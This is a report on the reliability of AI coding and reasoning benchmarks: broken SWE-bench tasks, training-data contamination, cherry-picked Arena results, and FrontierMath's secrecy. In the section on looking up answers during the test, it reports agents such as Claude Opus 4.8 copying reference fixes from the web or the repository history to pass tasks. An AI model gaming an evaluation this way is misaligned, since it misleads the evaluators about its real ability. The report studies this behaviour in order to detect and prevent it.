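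## Whether the new tasks are sound: three versions of SWE-bench

Even an evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest will get a misleading score if the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Faults have been hard to keep out of SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can repair real software. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of the benchmark's tasks. In February 2026 the company abandoned Verified and recommended a harder replacement, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July.

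### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. A user reports a bug by opening an "issue". A programmer then writes a change that fixes it, usually along with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Once the project has accepted the change, a benchmark maker can build a task from the issue, the code from before the fix, the programmer's solution, and the tests, which can be used to check other solutions.

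The AI agent receives the issue and the old code. It doesn't see the tests or the human programmer's solution, known as the reference fix. After the agent submits its own fix, the grading program runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and still should. The agent gets credit only if its fix passes all of them.

This method produces realistic tasks that a computer can grade, with little effort. But the programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to make them accept every other correct fix. The agent also has only the issue's text and the code, while people working on the project could ask each other what an unclear issue meant.

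The original benchmark, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI found that many descriptions were vague, that some tests rejected correct fixes, and that others could fail merely because of the operating system. It worked with the SWE-bench team on a better version. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems.

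Epoch AI once estimated that 5–10% of the Verified tasks were still faulty. These faults hardly mattered while models were failing far more than 10% of the tasks, but they began to matter as scores rose.

### The audit of Verified

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

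The most common flaw, in about 49 tasks, was a test that only one way of writing the fix could pass. The task pylint-4551, for example, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and includes a program for drawing diagrams of a project's structure. A user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the tests import it. If an agent gives its function a different name, or doesn't write a separate function, Python stops with an error before running the tests in that file, and the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

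In about 26 other tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. One example is sympy-18199, a task from a mathematics library, where the human programmer had fixed three bugs in one change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

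Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks more cheaply by giving two AI models each task's description and tests and asking whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. Both models answered yes for 23% of the tasks. On tasks that human reviewers had already judged, most of them clear cases, the pair of models caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

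Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets some bad fixes through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed fixes now passed. The difference suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct fixes, but it doesn't show exactly how many.

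### Models that knew the answers

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, since both the code and the reference fixes had been public for years. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns for each task and varied its approach as it went.

All three models reproduced parts of some reference fixes. Gemini recalled one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two new lines that had fixed a login function. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference fix, but the model put the lines too early in the function, where they would block some legitimate logins. GPT-5 could see the reference fixes and might have revealed parts of them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the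 questions for leaks.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks. Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the idea that training on public code makes such benchmarks invalid. He argues that models don't simply memorise the answers, because scores on these benchmarks start near 0%. This is a good reply to the claim that exposure alone is enough to pass, since early models had also trained on public code. It is less convincing for later models, which may memorise more of their training data and are more likely to have discussions of the benchmark in it.

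### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Suppose a programmer could solve every sound task but couldn't guess requirements missing from the description. By OpenAI's count, this programmer would fail 82 of the 500 tasks and score 83.6%. The best score in February, 80.9%, was just below that.

Later models scored well above it. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's own reports, lists scores of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. At 95.5%, Mythos 5 failed about 22 tasks. Even if all of them were among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed about 60 that OpenAI's reviewers had considered extremely difficult or impossible.

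Memorisation could explain this. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the setting around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Developers acknowledge the risk. In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that its memorisation checks flagged some problems in both Verified and Pro (quoted in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

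The models may also have guessed correctly. A programmer who knows a project's habits can often predict what its maintainers would name a function. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that nearly all the leading agents pass even though the tests require an arbitrary choice, such as the exact wording of an error message.

OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic. An "extremely difficult" task can still be solvable, and although o3 did not solve these tasks consistently, it may sometimes have solved them. A better model might find clues in the surrounding code that the reviewers missed.

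The explanation matters because remembering a fix doesn't show that a model can repair unfamiliar software. Guessing a project's conventions is a real skill, though a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the hidden details with and without access to the code. A model that can name the function without seeing the code has probably memorised it. Until someone runs that test on the newest models, scores above 84% are suspicious but don't prove that the models remembered the answers.

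### What Scale AI changed in Pro

Scale AI designed Pro to avoid known faults. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) notes that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks required changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes such small repairs, and its average reference fix changes 107 lines across about four files.

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and 858 are secret. The public tasks come from projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse, a choice meant to discourage AI developers from training on them.

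*SWE-Bench Pro* also tried to address hidden requirements. People rewrote each description, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expected. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternatives, although a detailed list of requirements also makes a problem easier. According to the paper's conference summary, a professional engineer confirmed that every problem was solvable.

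### The audits of Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro mainly because it had found less contamination there. Some models could reproduce details of the tasks, but none could reproduce a complete reference fix word for word. These findings did not show that the tests were fair.

The next day an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged people not to switch. Many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to cover. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied one. Other tests were wrong. One project had mistakenly programmed "is not one of" to mean "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before anyone corrected this. An agent therefore fails the task if its code correctly evaluates "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159, 4" as true.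 Another reviewer went through the whole public set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five months after recommending the benchmark. It reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running the tests and inspecting the code, before a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers separately examined each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

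SWE-Bench Pro had faults similar to those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

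### Why the ceiling on Pro is looser

If all the broken tasks rejected correct answers, the highest legitimate score on SWE-bench Pro would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. R&D World lists a score of 80.3% for Mythos 5, which is above both limits.

But some broken tasks don't hold scores down, because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The agent-assisted review found this fault in about 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. If these tasks are counted as passable, the ceiling rises to about 77% or 75%, respectively. Mythos 5 still scores slightly above that, but the engineers often gave one task several labels, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

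Weak tests also make a pass harder to interpret, because errors now both raise and lower scores. Verified has this problem too. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed Verified's tests were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) went further by writing plausible but wrong fixes and then adding tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that these stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). In 53 tasks, some of the new tests were at first too strict because they were tied too closely to the reference fix, and the team had to revise or remove them.

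With the stronger tests, 30 leading submissions to Verified would lose an average of about 73 tasks each. With the relaxed tests in Aggarwal and Hu, each of the top 30 would pass between 33 and 60 more tasks, although some of those passes would be undeserved. The two adjustments are similar in size and opposite in direction, so an average score may be roughly right even when hundreds of individual results are wrong. The ranking is less reliable, since relaxing the tests changed the positions of 28 of the 30 systems.

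### OpenAI as judge and competitor

OpenAI sells coding models that compete on both benchmarks. When it stopped endorsing Pro, its GPT-5.5 had a reported score of 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best. Sina's *双标?!* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Double standard?!", reports the accusation that OpenAI changed the test after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, had overtaken it.

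The timing is a fair reason to look for other evidence, and there is plenty. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used an AI audit and human checks to choose tasks for a different benchmark, and its quality threshold excluded 270 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

| Audit | Benchmark | What it measured | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Verified | Serious flaws, among 138 often-failed tasks | 16.4% |
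| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | Overly strict tests | 23% |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | Pro | Broken tasks, among 286 suspicious ones | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Pro | Broken tasks, among the same 286 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | Overly strict tests | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Pro | Tasks below its quality threshold | 37% |

The definitions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but every audit of Pro found faults in more than a quarter of its tasks. OpenAI had also criticised a benchmark it helped make, and used its own model as an example of contamination. The firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro in June, before OpenAI's audit, because some agents were copying fixes from the projects' stored history.

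Ganhotra's better complaint is that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit. With those verdicts, anyone could rescore every model on the sound tasks and see whether OpenAI's models gained more than other companies' models. He argues that no leaderboard should appear without a record of such verdicts.

Two weeks before OpenAI's first audit, Scale AI removed some outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025, according to its *SWE-bench_Pro-os*. The company's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, doesn't mention OpenAI's findings and still describes the benchmark as resistant to contamination by design.

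### Big gains and an uncertain leader

These faults are too small to account for the progress in coding. The rise on Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% overstates that progress, because the early tests limited each model to 50 turns and $2 per task. GPT-5 on its high setting scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% once Scale AI had relaxed them. The best early score without the cost limit was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43.6%, so the later rise was about 37 points. Even if all of Mythos 5's passes on the tasks that the engineers considered too weakly tested were false, it would still score about 71%. METR's time horizons, which come from different and mostly private tasks, also rose steeply over this period. Anyone who doubted in 2023 that AI agents would soon fix most bugs of the kind found in SWE-bench was wrong, though whether a project's maintainers would accept those fixes is a separate question.

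The benchmarks are much worse at showing which model is ahead. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 61.5% and GPT-5.4 scores 59.1%, but each score has a margin of error of more than three points. The developers' own figures put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Pro, 57.7% to 53.4%. But the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran both models with the same simple harness, and Claude led 56.7% to 50.5%.

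Even the 20-point gaps may not last. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, one point behind Fable 5.

It is also unclear how much of a high score reflects programming skill. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that removing the tests with hidden requirements from a similar benchmark left the ranking of agents largely intact. But those tests had shifted the scores and favoured agents that reproduced the original programmers' names for things. Scale AI's 858 secret tasks could help separate memory from skill, since they resemble the public ones and models are less likely to have seen them discussed as benchmark questions. But the company says it won't publish results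 on the secret tasks on its leaderboards.

Coding benchmarks can avoid hidden requirements. Ding found them in a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or AI summaries, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. *SWEPatchTest* audited DeepSWE's 113 tasks and kept 110, a far better result than Pro's. But with so few tasks, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so even a benchmark much sounder than Pro can fail to separate the leading models.

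## Whether contamination and gaming can be kept out of new benchmarks

A benchmark with no faulty tasks can still produce inflated scores. A model may have trained on the test items or on close imitations of them. An agent may look up the answers during the test. A developer may try many versions of a model and report only the best result. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. For example, keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a developer from submitting thirty versions and publishing only the best score.

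### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which often include public benchmarks and their answers. A model trained on a question and its answer enough times can reproduce the answer without working it out.

The clearest sign of contamination is a model reciting benchmark text it wasn't shown. OpenAI found some recitation in its probe of SWE-bench Verified, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it more systematically in four open base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The test gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming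 exercises, along with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble"). DeepSeek's model reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval. None of the recited text was in the input, so ERNIE had almost certainly trained on the tests.

Marking every recited item as wrong reduced ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The recitation proves that ERNIE saw the tests, but the adjusted score is a poor estimate of its ability. The adjustment harshly cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, though a model can recite a problem and still be able to solve it. It can also miss leaks because it counts only exact matches. Only 6% of HumanEval+ items counted as leaked, even though HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests.

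The evidence is less direct for finished assistants. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying each voice's range. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these may be good guesses, since choirs have conventional ranges. But in an earlier report, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule. A model guessing from the instructions should have followed the edited version.

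Researchers have also built statistical detectors, most of which check whether a model is unusually confident about the test items. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained small models on half the questions from six benchmarks, then tried ten detectors. The best one, which needs some knowledge of the training data, ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). After a short period of reinforcement learning, the detectors generally did worse, because the models had become about equally confident on both halves. Much of the unfair advantage remained, with one contaminated model averaging 45.6% after this training, compared with 40.5% for a clean one. When a model that had already learned to reason was contaminated in its final stage of training, most detectors did little better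 than chance, so a contaminated model can pass such a check.

A benchmark maker can make leaks easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code that appears in every file of the benchmark and almost nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete whatever contains it, and outsiders can test whether a finished model can complete it. This depends on developers running the search and on people including the code when they repost the questions on other websites. A model that completes the string was trained on a page that contained it, but not necessarily on a page with the answers.

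### Writing the test again

Another way to look for memorised answers is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. In the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without AI, and the team at Scale AI matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers.

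The new problems don't seem to have been harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, correctly picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8 points worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation. Microsoft's Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination had exaggerated these models' ability but didn't account for all of it.

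*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap could also come from imperfect matching, or from models having adapted to GSM8K's surface style. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on GSM8K, either. Zhang and colleagues thought the leading models might well have seen GSM8K but had become good enough at arithmetic that it made no difference. A parallel test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it trained on, which is less useful to know for most purposes.

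Testers can also edit existing tasks, which takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the edited ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the edited tasks are harder. To rule that out, testers would need human results on both versions, like those for GSM1k.

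The easiest method is to reword the questions, which should lower the score of a model that has memorised the exact text. In Paul's experiment, rewording barely changed model rankings, but this is weak evidence against contamination, because a model trained on a question and its answer can often still answer a reworded version.

### Practising on imitations

Developers usually filter benchmark questions out of their training data by searching for shared strings of text. These filters can miss items that set the same task in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did at least 76% of a set of competition programming problems. None of the standard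 filters removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

This can happen without any cheating. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions. But the duplicates still raise scores. The team trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on those puzzles and on the other half, which the model hadn't seen in any form. When duplicates made up about 4 in 10,000 training items, the team's estimate of their share in real training data, scores on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on text that was merely similar made almost no difference.

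Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise. The evidence for MuSR is thin, though. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, a set of detective stories, so that benchmark might not have detected a real improvement in reasoning.

These results weaken the case for parallel tests. If practice on imitations helps with every question of the same kind, a model that has practised on imitations of GSM8K will probably do well on GSM1k too, and comparing its scores on the two won't reveal the practice. Rewording the questions won't reveal it either. To detect it, outsiders need the training data, which few leading developers publish, or a test of the same ability in a very different format.

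Whether training on imitations of a benchmark's puzzles counts as gaming depends on what the score is used to claim. Students prepare for exams with past papers, and a model that has learned to solve MuSR puzzles from imitations can solve MuSR puzzles. The score becomes misleading when someone cites it as evidence of general reasoning.

Benchmark makers can also keep changing the questions. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that replaces about a sixth of its questions in each update, so the whole test turns over in roughly six months. Its questions draw on recent mathematics competitions, papers and news. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. But the new questions mostly resemble the old ones, so training on imitations still raises scores, and a question that has been public for five months offers little protection when developers release new models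 every few weeks. An entirely new format, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, offers more protection, at least until developers start to train on similar games.

### Looking up the answer during the test

The fix for a public SWE-bench task is already online, so an agent with web access may be able to find it without having memorised it. The agent may also find it in the project's stored history if the benchmark's makers left later changes in the copy they supplied.

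In June 2026 the company behind the coding tool Cursor measured how often this happens. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at the public SWE-bench Pro tasks without knowing which had passed. The model ran at its maximum effort setting, and in 63% of the successful attempts it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Usually it found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word.

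Cursor then removed the stored history and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63% of 87.1). If it could not have solved any of those tasks on its own, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had copied. An agent may copy a fix just because copying is quicker.

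The 73.0% score is imperfect too. Blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult, which could make the score too low. It doesn't stop the model from using fixes it remembers from training, or correct the broken tasks that OpenAI found in the benchmark.

Lookup can also change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points without. Cursor has a private benchmark to promote, but its study is more believable because Cursor published the finding that its own model dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro.

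Testers can catch a model looking up answers by reading logs, or by noticing that one score has risen while others haven't. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how the AI company Poolside caught it this way. The score of a model in training rose 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other tests. The task files still contained the projects' later history.

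Whether anyone told the agents not to look doesn't matter for judging a score. NIST defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. It cites a test by Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15%.

Lookup is easier to prevent than the other problems because the tester controls the machine the agent works on, except in tests of web research, which need the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) suggests a way to sort contamination in these tests, by whether the agent finds links that reveal the benchmark's name, a page that gives away context for the question, or a page that states the answer. Only the last reduces the task to copying, so testers can check the logs, discard those attempts, and treat the others with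 more caution.

### Picking the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Users supply new questions every day, so there is no answer key to leak.

Developers could still improve their scores by choosing which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

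Publishing only the best result raises the score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some random error, because a version may happen to meet generous voters or weak opponents. Write *σ* for the standard deviation of that error, and assume that it follows the usual bell curve. The chance that one version's error is below some level *x* is Φ(*x*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The chance that all ten errors are below *x* is that number to the tenth power:

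P(best of ten below *x*) = Φ(*x*/*σ*)¹⁰

This equals one half when Φ(*x*/*σ*) is 0.933, which happens at *x* = 1.50*σ*. The best of the ten scores therefore has a 50% chance of being at least 1.50 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 too high.

Singh and colleagues measured the error by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% margins, *σ* is about 11 points.

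| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if *σ* is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00*σ* | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25*σ* | 25 |

Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, so an advantage of 17 or 22 points is enough to gain several places.

Arena replied that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins, so the difference was not evidence of a problem. This is right about the copies, but a company exploits random variation of that size when it picks the best of many versions. Arena had a better answer to the paper's claim that testing ten versions could add about 100 points. That figure came from a simulation and depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. Elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for twenty versions, which doesn't fit the same assumption.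 Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

Arena also said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that helping developers find their best model was good. Versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is a real improvement. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the platform's first response didn't address cherry-picking, which he thought gave companies a strong incentive to game the site.

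In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* began to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model that was tested anonymously is preliminary until it has enough new votes. This is the right way to correct lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in choosing which version to release. Developers may still test several versions privately, and Arena doesn't publish the results of the rejected ones, which Singh and colleagues had wanted it to do.

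New votes don't correct for a model version that is especially good at pleasing Arena's voters. Developers also receive users' conversations with their unreleased models, and these conversations are ideal training data for Arena. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the size of the effect on the real site is unknown.

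Outsiders can rarely detect selective reporting, because only the developer, and sometimes the platform, knows how many versions the developer tried. On a public benchmark, a developer can try as many as it likes. A new benchmark's operators can limit the number of attempts, publish all of them, or retest the winner. The retest needs new questions, because a version that scored well on the old ones by luck would score well on them again.

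### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Private test sets are the most common defence against contamination and gaming. They keep the answers off the web and make it harder to practise for the test, though they don't seem to saturate any later than public ones. The evidence on saturation is thin. Private sets work only if developers don't have the questions, and FrontierMath seemed to meet that condition when it appeared in November 2024.

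OpenAI's support for FrontierMath became public on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced o3's score on it. In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written problems under strict secrecy without knowing who was paying. By 21 January *Fortune* had covered the reaction in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

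Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set, so the set hadn't been available to check o3's announced score. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

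Epoch AI admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI could keep that promise and still benefit by using the problems to decide which experimental versions to develop further, which would be another case of picking the best of many results. OpenAI staff denied having used the problems to guide o3's development, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that they had. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

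Since then, disclosure has changed more than access. Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about funding and data access, and it now publishes a list of its funders. According to the benchmark's page, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. By then, people had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Outsiders had found the faults in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro within about six months of release because anyone could read the questions.

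Keeping a test secret makes it harder to leak but also harder for outsiders to check, and benchmark makers can't fully avoid this tradeoff. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process, and counts Scale AI and Chatbot Arena among them. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

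Benchmark makers can keep problems private for a time and still allow outside checks. GSM1k came with a promise to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, and a few extra problems were held back in case the main set leaked. A benchmark maker can also let an independent expert examine a random sample in confidence. If 42% of the problems have errors, a random dozen will contain about five flawed ones, so even a small audit of FrontierMath would probably have revealed that something was wrong.

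A few kinds of benchmark question do not need to be kept secret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 Erdős problems that were all unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to leak. The problems are public, and each is stated precisely in the proof-checking language Lean, which lets anyone check a proposed proof by computer.

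## Whether scores on old and new benchmarks can be compared

Even a benchmark that nobody can leak or game starts a new series of scores. Models took years to do well on the first ARC-AGI puzzles but only months to do well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. AI may have been improving much faster by then, or the games may be so similar in difficulty that a model able to finish a few of them is close to finishing most. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because they come from different tests.

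Each test on its own also gives a misleading picture of how fast models are improving. Scores on an old test level off near the ceiling even if models keep improving, which looks like a slowdown. On its replacement, models may score near zero for a while and then improve sharply, which looks like a breakthrough. People need to put old and new tests on one scale to judge whether progress is speeding up.

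### Linking tests through shared models

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different exams. One solution is item response theory, a family of statistical methods that use students' answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and infers their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them.

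Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = σ( *α*(*C* − *D*) ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

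With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Rise in capability, measured from the test's difficulty | Change in score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% | 23 points |
| 1 to 2 | 73% to 88% | 15 points |
| 2 to 3 | 88% to 95% | 7 points |
| 3 to 4 | 95% to 98% | 3 points |

The model improves by the same amount in each row, but the last improvement barely raises the score. Faulty tasks can hide it altogether. If 4% of the tasks reject correct answers, a model that should score 98% gets about 94%, and the formula would place it 2.8 units above the test's difficulty instead of 4.

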